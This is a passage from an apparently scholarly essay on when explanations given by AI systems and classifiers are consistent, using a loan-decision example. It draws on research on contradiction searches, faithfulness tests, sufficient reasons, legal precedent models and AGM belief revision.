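Charitable interpretation also has a drawback for the person who receives the explanation. If "everyone on a fixed-term contract lacks a secure income" is read as excluding people with large savings, the three statements about Ben are consistent. But Ana would have wanted to know about that exception, because she might have large savings too. An auditor who reads the exception into Ben's case should also apply it to hers and check whether the refusal still follows. A generalisation that allows exceptions also gives weaker support for conclusions about individual cases. "All birds can fly" would guarantee that a particular sparrow can fly, but "birds normally fly" only makes it likely.

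### Searching for contradictions

The first systematic tests tried to provoke contradictions. Camburu and colleagues used an early model that read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decided whether the premise entailed the hypothesis, contradicted it or left it open. It also wrote an explanation. The researchers kept the premise fixed and searched for a new hypothesis that would make the model contradict its own explanation:

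1. They turned the explanation into an opposing one, by deleting "not" or by changing its form. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", for example, became "Eat implies sleep".
2. A second model, trained to work backwards from explanations to hypotheses, proposed a hypothesis that might produce the opposing explanation.
3. They gave this hypothesis to the original model and counted a success if the opposing explanation came back word for word.

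In one case, the premise described a man snowboarding. The model explained that snowboarding is done outside when the hypothesis was that he was outside in the snow, but that it is not done outside when the hypothesis was only that he was outside. The search produced 1,044 contradictory pairs from 9,824 test items, and 540 of the pairs were distinct. About 82 percent of the new hypotheses in a sample were realistic, which implies roughly 443 distinct, realistic pairs, or 4.5 percent of the test items. The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none.

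Jang and colleagues used a broader search that could also add a "not", replace an adjective with its opposite or swap in an unrelated noun. They ran both searches on the same model, WT5-base. The older search found contradictions for 2.19 percent of the test items in ten days, and the new one found them for 12.88 percent in 40 minutes. The percentages therefore depend as much on the search as on the model. They also don't measure how often an ordinary user would run into a contradiction, because ordinary users don't choose their questions to produce one.

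More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. Human raters found WT5-base's explanations for a set of multiple-choice questions more convincing than those of another model, CAGE, but the search found contradictions for 0.95 percent of WT5-base's items and 0.42 percent of CAGE's. Many of the contradictions involved common knowledge. For example, WT5-base generated one explanation stating that a dirt bike is a motorbike and another stating that it isn't. Jang and colleagues therefore tried adding relevant facts from a database to each input. This reduced WT5-base's contradiction rate on the sentence pairs only from 12.88 to 11.45 percent, and about a fifth of the remaining contradictions across the models were new. But when the added facts included that a dirt bike is a kind of motorcycle, WT5-base described it as a motorbike in both explanations.

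### Explanations that would fit the opposite answer

An explanation can be unhelpful without contradicting anything. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) includes an example in which GPT-4 explains why a hotel review might be genuine and why it might be fake. Both explanations cite the review's very positive language. The review may well be full of praise, so both can be true, but the praise cannot distinguish a genuine review from a fake one.

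Zhao and Daumé measure how far an explanation favours the model's answer over the opposite answer. For a question $q$, an answer $a$, its negation $\neg a$ and an explanation $e$, the score is

$$C(e) = \log \frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log \frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)},$$

where $M(a \mid q, e)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $a$ after reading the question and the explanation. A positive score means that the explanation makes the model more confident in its answer, and a negative score means that it makes the model less confident. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation with a negative score inconsistent. They tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, after training them to spot fake hotel and product reviews. Between 62 and 86 percent of the explanations had negative scores.

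A negative score can reflect only a small drop in confidence. Suppose a model is 99 percent sure that a review is fake, and 95 percent sure after reading its own explanation. With natural logarithms, the score is $\log 19 - \log 99 \approx -1.65$, so the explanation counts as inconsistent even though the model remains almost certain. The trained models were very accurate at spotting fake reviews, so they may often have been this confident before they saw an explanation. The measure also compares an explanation with an answer, so it cannot detect when two explanations contradict each other about Ana's contract.

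Zhao and Daumé raised the score by training the models to prefer their higher-scoring explanations. On hotel reviews, the average rose from 1.3 to 5.1 for the best model, Yi-1.5, and from −5.6 to −0.5 for the worst, Mistral. The new explanations also helped other models learn to imitate the original models' answers. To address the sparrow problem, Chen, Singh and colleagues trained models on artificial examples whose explanations agree across related questions. This raised consistency by a relative 10 percent on four datasets used in training and 4.5 percent on seven others.

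These gains are modest, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Training made models more specific about what would change their answers, but the models were often wrong. Their explanations helped weaker models predict their answers but misled stronger ones. Before the training, explanations had not helped, even those from a model with 397 billion parameters. These results conflict with the more positive findings of Mayne and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks were different.

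### Asking the same question in two directions

A simple way to look for contradictions in larger models is to ask whether X is bigger than Y and then, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. The researchers filtered out pairs for which "yes" to both or "no" to both could be right, and each model answered each question ten times. They counted a pair only if the model did far worse on one version than on the other and its mistakes fitted a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. These criteria exclude most one-off mistakes.

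The rates ranged from 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Newer models were not always better. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84 percent, compared with 0.45 percent for a version of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Later ones may well do better on such simple questions, but these results don't establish steady improvement.

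Some of the pairs contain plain contradictions, as when a model gave different release dates for the same film and so reached the same answer to both questions. In others, the model changed its standard between questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern hemisphere. Asked the reverse question, it answered that the salt flat is not south of the river either, because the two are on different continents and the comparison has no practical meaning. The explanations are consistent about where the places are, but only the first uses hemispheres to settle the question. By that standard, the second answer should have been "yes".

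*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports a much higher contradiction rate, up to 78 percent, but the figure is hard to interpret. Three small models answered moral dilemmas, each posed in three wordings meant to reflect the same school of ethics. The researchers translated the answers into logical formulas and compared them in pairs. The 78 percent is seven of nine pairs, three from each model, for one dilemma under one school. Averaged over the four dilemmas, the rate was 25 percent for duty-based ethics and 22 percent for utilitarianism.

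The examples are also less contradictory than the label suggests. The 78 percent dilemma concerns lying to a dying mother with dementia, who keeps asking for her late husband. One wording asks whether lying to her is morally correct, and another asks about telling her the truth. Llama 3.1 8B's reply to the first was that the answer depends on motives and consequences, and its reply to the second was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two standards are not identical, but different considerations can matter to the same decision.

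In another example, about library funding, the model called spending on small branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". The translation into a formula turned this into an obligation, which contradicted a second answer that allowed favouring busy branches. If the first answer meant only that spending on small branches is permissible, there is no contradiction. Any method that uses formulas depends on this kind of translation. Salla and colleagues, whose questions were much more clear-cut, judged about 93 percent of the translations they checked to be right.

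### Whether a long record has to be consistent

A record doesn't need 1,000 explanations before it probably contains a mistake. If the lender has issued 200, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

The lender should be 87 percent confident that at least one explanation is false, although it has good grounds for each one. This figure assumes that the mistakes are independent. If they all came from one faulty data feed, so that either every explanation was wrong or none was, the chance that at least one is false would be only 1 percent. Real mistakes probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

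If the lender admits that at least one of its explanations is false, it is in the same position as the author in the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson published in 1965. The author remembers mistakes in earlier books and so admits that the new one contains at least one false statement. The author can see that this admission is inconsistent with the statements in the new book, but Makinson argued that it is rational to believe all of them and the admission too.

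One reply is that the author should write a more careful preface, such as "This book may contain mistakes", which is compatible with every statement in the book. But "may" understates the belief of an author who is 87 percent sure that there is a mistake.

Another reply is that the author is very confident in each statement but doesn't fully believe it, which the laws of probability allow. But then almost nothing in a long book would count as something its author believes, and most of what people remember wouldn't count as belief either.

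Hannes Leitgeb suggested in 2014 that an author who publishes a book claims only that the vast majority of its statements are true. The lender can honestly say the same about its letters. That is less useful to Ana, who received only one letter and needs to know whether she can rely on it.

Henry Kyburg, who had raised a similar puzzle about lotteries a few years before Makinson, rejected the step from accepting each of many statements to accepting all of them together. On his view, the lender can stand by every letter it sent and still refuse to say that they are all correct. This seems the best fit for explanations, because people mostly use them one or a few at a time. The whole record still fails the formal definition of consistency, because the 200 explanations and the admission cannot all be true. But if Kyburg is right, that failure doesn't show that the lender was wrong to give any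 of them.

On Kyburg's view, it is hard to say when people may still combine statements. Ana may certainly compare two explanations of her own case and object that they conflict. Probability helps explain why that differs from pooling 200 explanations.

### How much doubt a contradiction creates

Take any $n$ statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$ that cannot all be true. Whatever the facts are, at least one statement is false, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1:

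$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - P(s_i)\big) \geq 1.$$

The average of these $n$ probabilities is therefore at least $1/n$, and at least one of them must be that high. So for at least one statement,

$$P(s_i) \leq 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

This is a special case of a result that Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies it to language models. The result is that in a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion never exceeds the sum of the doubts about the premises. When the premises lead to a contradiction, the conclusion is certainly false, so the doubts about the premises must add up to at least 1.

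Bets illustrate the same point. Suppose the assistant is 80 percent confident that Ana's contract is fixed-term and 70 percent confident that it is permanent, and bets accordingly. It pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the contract is fixed-term, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is permanent. At most one ticket can pay out, so the assistant loses at least 50 cents of the $1.50 it spent.

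For a contradictory pair, the limit is 50 percent. At least one of the two explanations of Ana's case therefore has a probability of at most 50 percent, and nobody should have given it to her as a fact. The limit rises to 67 percent for three statements that cannot all be true, 90 percent for ten, and 99.5 percent for 200. In a raffle with 200 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on each have a probability of exactly 99.5 percent, yet they cannot all be true. So when it takes hundreds of explanations to produce a contradiction, every one of them can still have excellent support.

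The seriousness of a contradiction depends on $n$, the size of the smallest group of explanations that conflict, so a contradictory pair is just as serious in a record of 200 explanations as it would be on its own. If the contradiction depends on uncertain background knowledge $K$, the upper limit on the probability of the group's least probable explanation becomes $1 - P(K)/n$. For a contradictory pair and background knowledge that is 90 percent certain, that limit is 55 percent.

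Small conflicts are also the easiest to find. Dragonevskiy notes that checking whether a set of confidence levels is fully coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. The work grows far more slowly if the check covers only groups up to a fixed size. A lender with 200 statements can have a computer check every pair and every group of three, where a contradiction creates the most doubt.

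The inequality can also help the auditor work out which statement to doubt. Suppose the auditor is 95 percent sure from Ben's file that his contract is fixed-term, and 90 percent sure from his bank statements that his income is secure. The doubts about those two statements add up to 15 percent, so the doubt about the third, that everyone on a fixed-term contract lacks a secure income, must be at least 85 percent.

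## Reasons that conflict although the statements do not

The assistant says it declined Ana because her contract is fixed-term. It says it approved Ben, who is also on a fixed-term contract, because his savings cover a year of payments. The two explanations don't contradict each other. Both facts may be true, and each may have influenced the decision it is meant to explain. But Ana can still object that Ben was approved despite having the same kind of contract.

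Whether she has a point depends on what the assistant's "because" meant. It could mean that a fixed-term contract is enough for a refusal, whatever else is in the file. It could also mean that the contract outweighed everything in Ana's favour, in which case something stronger in another file could outweigh the contract. Computer scientists and legal theorists have worked out both readings in detail, and the readings differ on which pairs of explanations conflict.

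### Reasons that guarantee the answer

A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the answer in every case that has them. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study programs that find such reasons for a classifier, meaning any system that gives each case one answer from a fixed list. A case $x$ assigns a value to every feature, such as "contract: fixed-term". An explanation $E$ is a set of such values, and $\kappa(x)$ is the classifier's answer. Checking every possible case usually takes too long, so these programs, called explainers, work from a sample $D$, such as the applications that a lender has already decided. Within the sample, $E$ is a sufficient reason for the answer to $x$ when

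$$E \subseteq x \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(y) = \kappa(x) \text{ for every } y \in D \text{ such that } E \subseteq y.$$

In words, the case has the cited features, and every case in the sample that has them gets the same answer.

Amgoud and colleagues list ten properties, or axioms, that one might want an explainer to have. Three have plainer names here, with the originals in brackets.

| Axiom | What it requires |
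|---|---|
| Feasibility | An explanation cites only features that the case has. |
| Validity | No case in the sample has the cited features and a different answer. |
| Guaranteed existence (Success) | Every case in the sample gets at least one explanation. |
| Compatibility (Coherence) | Explanations of different answers never fit one and the same combination of features. |
| Brevity (Irreducibility) | Dropping any cited feature would make the explanation fit some case in the sample with a different answer. |
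| Strong Irreducibility | The same as brevity, except that the case with a different answer may be any possible case. |
| Completeness | The explainer gives every explanation that is valid in the sample. |
| Strong Completeness | The explainer gives every explanation that holds in all possible cases. |
| Monotonicity | A larger sample never removes an explanation. |
| Counter-Monotonicity | A larger sample never adds an explanation. |

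Despite their names, the two "strong" axioms demand less than the ordinary versions.

Ana's objection relies on the compatibility axiom. Amgoud and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with two binary features. Suppose the classifier answers "no" to the case (0, 0), and the explanation is that the first feature is 0. It answers "yes" to (1, 1), and the explanation is that the second feature is 1. Both explanations can be true of every case in the sample. But both reasons apply to the case (0, 1), and the classifier can give it only one answer, so at least one of the reasons doesn't guarantee the answer it seemed to guarantee. Citing the second feature both times would have avoided the clash, because that feature can't be both 0 and 1 in the same case.

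Ben's case strengthens the objection to the assistant's explanation because he is a real applicant with both features. If "fixed-term" were a sufficient reason for refusal, the assistant would have had to decline him. It approved him, so on this reading the reason Ana received was not sufficient, and she is right to object.

### Why short explanations clash

It would be nice to have an explainer whose reasons are always short and never clash. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no explainer working from samples can always satisfy feasibility, guaranteed existence, compatibility and brevity together. Their proof uses a sample of three cases with three different answers, which translates easily into loan applications. Suppose the lender has decided only these three:

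| Applicant | Contract | Savings | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | fixed-term | small | decline |
| Carla | permanent | large | approve |
| David | permanent | small | refer to a human |

1. Guaranteed existence means that Ana must get an explanation, and feasibility means that it can cite only her contract, her savings or both.
2. "Small savings" won't do. David has small savings too, so he would satisfy both Ana's reason and his own, although their answers differ. That violates compatibility.
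3. "Fixed-term and small savings" is too long. Dropping the savings leaves "fixed-term", which doesn't fit anyone in the sample with a different answer.
4. So Ana's explanation has to be "fixed-term". By the same argument, Carla's has to be "large savings", because David has a permanent contract as well.
5. An applicant with a fixed-term contract and large savings would satisfy both reasons, so compatibility fails after all.

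Ben would be such an applicant. Nothing is wrong with the lender's three decisions, and each explanation is correct for everyone in the table. The clash comes from keeping the explanations short while looking at only a few cases. So it seems unfair to treat every clash between short reasons as a sign that the underlying decisions are confused.

When a system cannot give everyone an explanation that is both brief and compatible with the others, Amgoud and colleagues think it should give up brevity. People may have a legal right to an explanation, which rules out silence, and incompatible guarantees are errors. In Ana's case, little is lost by giving a longer explanation. "Because your contract is fixed-term and your savings are small" is compatible with Carla's and David's explanations, and it tells Ana more about what she might change.

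Avoiding such conflicts can lengthen explanations much more than this. Amgoud and colleagues also tried their methods on a data set of 101 zoo animals, each with 16 features and one of seven classes. A short explanation for classifying the antelope as a mammal is that it gives milk, and one for classifying the crow as a bird is that it has feathers. No animal in the data has both features, but the feature list allows for one that does. An explainer that accepts only reasons that clash with no other candidate reason needed 14 of the 16 features to explain the antelope's classification, including its tail and its four legs, and few people would find such a long explanation helpful.

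Another method is to build a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, that gives the right answer for every animal in the sample, and then explain the tree. The antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow is a bird because it has feathers and gives no milk. These reasons are short and compatible, but they explain the tree's answers rather than the classifier's. The two may disagree about animals outside the sample, and many other trees would fit the sample equally well. The reasons are neat because they come from the tree, so they may not show how the classifier itself works.

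### Checking every possible case

Sufficient reasons no longer clash if the explainer checks all possible cases instead of a sample. Suppose $E$ guarantees "decline" in every possible case and $E'$ guarantees "approve". A case with all the features in both would have to get two answers, but a classifier gives only one. Amgoud and colleagues show that such explanations always exist and can also be brief, provided that one judges brevity against all possible cases. For example, if the lender would approve an applicant like Ben, "fixed-term" is no longer enough to explain Ana's refusal. The explanation must also include her small savings, because without them it would fit Ben.

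When two sample-based reasons conflict, at least one of them must fail outside the sample, in a case that has both sets of features. An auditor can invent such an applicant, submit the file and see which reason fails.

Checking a reason against every possible applicant is rarely practical. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible applicants, and no known method for testing whether a reason is sufficient is fast for every kind of classifier. Testing a reason on a sample takes time roughly proportional to the number of cases times the number of features. Language models are harder to check because they read free text, so there is no fixed list of features to work through. They may also give different answers for the same file. If a model declines Ana on one run and approves her on the next, neither answer has a sufficient reason, because even her whole file doesn't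 guarantee that answer.

Whether a conflict matters can also depend on which cases are really possible. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, leave out combinations that can't occur, such as a pregnant man. If no animal could have feathers and give milk, the short explanations of the antelope and the crow would never apply to the same animal, and the clash between them would be harmless. This answer doesn't work for Ana, since plenty of people on fixed-term contracts have savings.

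When impossible cases are left out, a fact that the system ignores can count as a sufficient reason for its answer. In a loan version of one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a system approves everyone on a permanent contract and uses no other information, and every civil servant has a permanent contract. "She is a civil servant" is then a sufficient reason for approval, although the system ignores occupation. Cooper and Amgoud remove such reasons by preferring explanations that cover more cases, and "permanent contract" covers all civil servants and other people too. A sufficient reason may therefore not be a faithful one, because it can guarantee the answer without having had any part in producing it.

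### Reasons that outweigh other reasons

In everyday life, few people who give a reason mean that it would settle every case. Someone who says "I stayed in because it was raining" doesn't mean they would have stayed in if the house had caught fire. On a more modest reading, giving a reason means only that it outweighed the opposing reasons in that case.

Courts have a lot of experience with reasons of this kind, since later courts are supposed to respect earlier decisions whose judgments never list every exception. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, set out a theory of how this works, which legal theorists call the reason model. It starts with factors, facts that favour one side or the other. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A decided case $c$ consists of the factors present, $X$, the reason the court gave, $R$,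 and the outcome. The case also reveals a priority between reasons. If $U$ is a reason for the losing side and $V$ a reason for the winning side, then

$$U <_c V \quad \text{exactly when} \quad U \subseteq X \text{ and } R \subseteq V.$$

The reason stated for a decision, and any stronger reason that contains it, outranks every reason the losing side had in that case. A set of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks each of two reasons above the other.

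To apply this to the loans, suppose that Ana's savings also cover a year of payments. Her file then has one factor against her and one in her favour. By declining her "because her contract is fixed-term", the assistant ranks the contract higher:

$$\{\text{savings}\} <_{\text{Ana}} \{\text{fixed-term}\}.$$

Ben has the same two factors, and the assistant approves him "because his savings cover a year of payments":

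$$\{\text{fixed-term}\} <_{\text{Ben}} \{\text{savings}\}.$$

Each reason now outranks the other, so the priorities form a cycle. Ana's complaint is justified even if every sentence in both explanations is true, because her savings were as good as Ben's but only his were given enough weight.

If Ana's savings are small, there is no cycle. Declining her then shows only that a fixed-term contract outweighs whatever else she had in her favour, and Ben had something she lacked. The two explanations are worded the same in both versions of the story, so an auditor who has only the stated reasons can't tell whether they conflict and has to look at both files.

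A further factor can also remove the cycle. Suppose again that Ana's savings cover a year, but that Ben also has a guarantor, someone who will repay the loan if he can't. The assistant approves him "because his savings cover a year of payments and he has a guarantor". The two decisions now fit into a single order:

$$\{\text{savings}\} < \{\text{fixed-term}\} < \{\text{savings}, \text{guarantor}\}.$$

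The assistant has to cite the guarantor to remove the cycle. If the guarantor is in Ben's file but the explanation mentions only his savings, the approval still ranks savings above the contract. Mullins (2026) makes the same point in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* with an imaginary case about a pet crocodile. A court lets an airline turn the leashed crocodile away because it is a safety risk. A second passenger then wants to bring an assistance dog, which is also leashed and also a risk. The second court may rule for this passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, but not because it is leashed, since the first court has already ranked the risk above the leash.

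The lender could try to escape the cycle by rereading Ana's explanation. If her file also shows a short credit history and Ben's does not, the lender could now say that her refusal depended on the contract and the credit history together. Courts do something similar when they read an earlier judgment more narrowly than its wording suggests. Mullins proves that this never makes a consistent set of decisions inconsistent. But if courts may do it without limit, the reasons they gave stop mattering. The lender could reread every refusal as depending on everything unfavourable in the file. Ana's refusal would then require the lender to decline only applicants with every unfavourable factor she had and no favourable factor she lacked. Mullins defends the reason model by treating such rereadings as a limited form of overruling, which needs its own justification. This seems right for explanations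 too. Ana may have made plans based on the reason she received, and the lender shouldn't be able to narrow it quietly once it becomes inconvenient.

### Deciding the next case after a conflict

Real collections of court or lending decisions probably contain some cycles. The original reason model allows a new decision only if the whole collection stays consistent. Adding a case never removes a priority, so once the collection contains a cycle, no new decision can satisfy this rule, and a lender following it would have to stop lending.

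Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a more forgiving rule that Horty had suggested: a new decision must not add any new conflicts. Let $\Gamma$ be the earlier decisions, $c$ the new one, and $\mathrm{inc}(\Gamma)$ the set of pairs of reasons that outrank each other in $\Gamma$. The rule is

$$\mathrm{inc}(\Gamma \cup \{c\}) \subseteq \mathrm{inc}(\Gamma).$$

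Suppose the lender has created the cycle between Ana and Ben. A third applicant, Farid, has a fixed-term contract, savings that cover a year and a missed payment on an old loan. The lender can decline him because of the contract, since that only repeats the ranking from Ana's case. It is not allowed to approve him because of his savings, since that would rank savings above a fixed-term contract combined with a missed payment. Ben's approval doesn't support that ranking, because Ben never missed a payment, and Ana's refusal counts against it. So Farid's case has a clear answer even though the two earlier decisions conflict. Canavotto works through a similar example about people who want to move their tax residence abroad.

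Canavotto proves that the rule always allows at least one decision and never requires two opposite ones. This makes a cycle of reasons much less harmful than a contradiction, which in standard logic implies every statement. The rule is also practical to check. Ten factors on each side produce more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, but Canavotto's shortcut compares a new decision directly with earlier ones. For a lender with 100 refusals and 100 approvals, this takes at most 300 comparisons.

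The rule gives no guidance about an applicant with exactly the same factors as Ana and Ben, because either answer only repeats an existing conflict. Canavotto suggests counting the earlier decisions that support and oppose each option here. That may work for courts, which decide cases one at a time and with some care. But an automated lender can produce thousands of nearly identical decisions in an afternoon, so the count might mostly reflect who happened to apply. The rule also doesn't help Ana, who had the same factors as Ben but got a different answer, because it only guides the lender's decisions after a conflict has arisen.

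### Reasons that change direction

The reason model compares reasons only in pairs, so it can miss a longer loop. Suppose that in four different cases, savings outweigh a missed payment, a missed payment outweighs a guarantor, a guarantor outweighs a fixed-term contract, and a fixed-term contract outweighs savings. If each case contains only those two factors, no two reasons outrank each other, so the four decisions count as consistent under the model. Yet no fixed ranking of the four factors fits them all. An auditor who thinks that each factor has a fixed weight should object to calling the decisions consistent, but a factor's weight may depend on what else is in the file.

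In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue.

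Suppose Ana wants a six-month loan, her fixed-term contract has two years left, and her employer can't end it early. Another applicant has a permanent contract that either side can end with a month's notice. For this loan, Ana's contract is safer, and a sensible lender might count it in her favour. So an assistant that cites "fixed-term" against one applicant and in favour of another isn't necessarily making a mistake.

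A natural reply is that if a reason changes direction, something must have changed it, and the assistant should be able to say what. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued that holism is compatible with general principles, because a principle can include the conditions under which a reason weakens or reverses. One such principle is that a fixed-term contract counts against an applicant unless it is sure to outlast the loan. Horty and Bench-Capon deal with reversals similarly. In an example they take from the computer scientist Henry Prakken, hot weather favours jogging and wet weather doesn't, but hot and wet weather together favour it. They treat hot, wet and hot-and-wet as three factors, each of which always favours the same side.

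Ana only needs to know what made the difference between her case and the other applicant's. She doesn't need a complete list of such conditions, which may be impossible, as Dancy would probably say. If the two explanations leave out the condition that made the difference, nobody can use them to work out what will happen to a third applicant. The decisions could still be right, since experts can sometimes judge well without being able to say how.

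Requiring a condition that can be stated isn't enough, because one can always be found. The lender could say that fixed-term contracts count against people whose names begin with A. If any difference between two files can serve as a new factor, no two reasons ever have to conflict, much as earlier reasons become worthless if they can be reinterpreted without limit. A good condition should also make sense of other cases, including ones that nobody had in mind when the assistant stated it.

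The opposite of a reason also doesn't have to count the other way. In Mullins's example, a company sues a rival for stealing its trade secrets. Evidence that the rival bribed an employee helps the company, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the rival. Similarly, a lender may count a fixed-term contract against Ana but regard a permanent one as merely normal.

### Whether a stated reason carries over

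These theories set a standard for what a reason should imply for other cases, and Mayne and colleagues tested how well real explanations meet it. Five predictors, four of which were also among the 18 models studied, saw a model's answer to one question, with and without its explanation, and predicted its answer to a similar question. The questions covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees who might leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features.

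With GPT-5.2, explanations raised the average accuracy of these predictions from 72.5 to 82.05 percent. As a share of the room for improvement, this is

$$\frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} \approx 0.347,$$

or about 35 percent. The lowest score was 11.0 percent, for the smallest Qwen 3 model, and the highest was 36.5 percent, for Gemma 3 4B, which is also fairly small. In the Qwen family, scores rose steadily with size, but the large commercial models showed no such trend.

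In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation gave her short time at the company as the strongest risk, while Sonnet 4.5's cited her low salary and junior position for her age and degree. In the second question, she had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both of these answers right when they saw each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations. Neither explanation gave a sufficient reason, but each identified the factor that carried the most weight.

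This example is unusually clear. In all five families of models, a model's own explanation beat one from another family, but by an average of only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on the same score. Any competent model that gave the same answer can apparently provide much of what makes an explanation useful.

The scores also varied by subject, averaging 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent on the dilemmas, which means that predictors did worse after reading its explanations. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. A predictor that knew the largest Qwen model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8 percent, compared with the 35.6 percent achieved with the model's explanations.

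GPT-5.2 changed its choice in one dilemma when the researchers swapped the sexes. It first chose to let the car continue straight into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, rather than swerve into four women crossing on a red signal. Mayne and colleagues summarise its explanation as a principle of "not taking active measures", but in the full transcripts that phrase comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which made the same choice. GPT-5.2's own explanation was that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people, and that pedestrians deserve special protection even when they are crossing illegally. With the women in the car and the men on the crossing, both models chose to swerve.

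If the stated reasons were meant to be sufficient, they were not, because every feature that GPT-5.2 cited was still there in the second case and the answer still changed. If they were only meant to outweigh the reasons for swerving, something in the second case must have been strong enough to reverse the result, and only the sex of the people involved had changed. Holism allows in principle for a condition such as "avoid swerving unless carrying straight on would kill women rather than men". A model could state that condition openly, but it would then be defending a very different view from the one it gave. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the change could be chance, although it is suggestive that two models from different companies changed in the same direction.

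Most misleading explanations seem to come from a model's trouble describing how it weighed plainly relevant facts, rather than from a hidden preference of this kind. Mayne and colleagues found that, in the income questions, explanations were most likely to mislead all five predictors when education or occupation changed. Changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference. In one of the exceptions, Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation relied mainly on her being a manager and mentioned neither race nor marital status, yet it predicted the opposite for a Black divorced woman with the same job. Because both race and marital status changed, the pair doesn't show which of them mattered.

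## Changing an explanation after new evidence

In step 4 of the loan case, a document shows that Ana's contract was permanent all along. The assistant, which had called it fixed-term, now calls it permanent. Its two statements contradict each other just as they do in step 3, but this time the assistant learned something new between them, so sticking to "fixed-term" would have been a mistake.

The standard theory of how beliefs should change in such cases is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). According to Freund and Lehmann's *Belief revision and rational inference* (1994), the theory assumes that the agent is learning about a world that stays the same, that it has good reason to trust new information over old beliefs when the two conflict, and that it tries to keep as many of its old beliefs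 as it can. Step 4 fits these assumptions if the document is genuine. Step 5 doesn't, because the contract itself changes, which calls for a different logic.

### The eight postulates

AGM lists postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable way of revising beliefs should meet, and more than one way can meet them. Let $K$ now stand for everything the assistant is committed to, including background knowledge. In April, $K$ contains the claims that Ana's contract is fixed-term and that her savings are small, both of which the assistant took from the same file. $K*p$ is the result of revising $K$ by new information $p$. $K+p$ is the result of adding $p$ and removing nothing, so $K+p = Cn(K \cup \{p\})$. The table gives the postulates as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them. In the examples, $p$ is "Ana's contract is permanent" unless otherwise noted.

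| Postulate | In symbols | In words | In step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K*p = Cn(K*p)$ | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them. | If the assistant accepts "permanent", it accepts "not fixed-term". |
| Success | $p \in K*p$ | The agent accepts the new information. | The assistant accepts "permanent". |
| Inclusion | $K*p \subseteq K+p$ | The agent adds only $p$ and what follows from $p$ and the old beliefs. | No effect, because $p$ contradicts $K$. |
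| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K*p = K+p$ | If $p$ is compatible with the old beliefs, they all stay. | Doesn't apply, because $p$ contradicts $K$. |
| Consistency | $K*p$ is consistent if $p$ is | Consistent information never leads to contradictory beliefs. | The assistant gives up "fixed-term". |
| Extensionality | If $(p \leftrightarrow q) \in Cn(\varnothing)$, then $K*p = K*q$ | Logically equivalent information has the same effect. | "Permanent and full-time" has the same effect as "full-time and permanent". |
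| Superexpansion | $K*(p \wedge q) \subseteq (K*p)+q$ | Learning $p$ and $q$ together adds nothing beyond learning $p$ and then adding $q$. | The document also shows that Ana started in 2019. Learning both facts at once adds nothing extra. |
| Subexpansion | If $\neg q \notin Cn(K*p)$, then $(K*p)+q \subseteq K*(p \wedge q)$ | If $q$ is compatible with the beliefs after learning $p$, learning both together loses nothing either. | Learning both facts at once loses nothing, unless "permanent" had already ruled out 2019. |

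Inclusion has no effect in step 4 because adding "permanent" to beliefs that include "fixed-term" produces a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so $K+p$ contains every sentence in the language, and any outcome is part of it.

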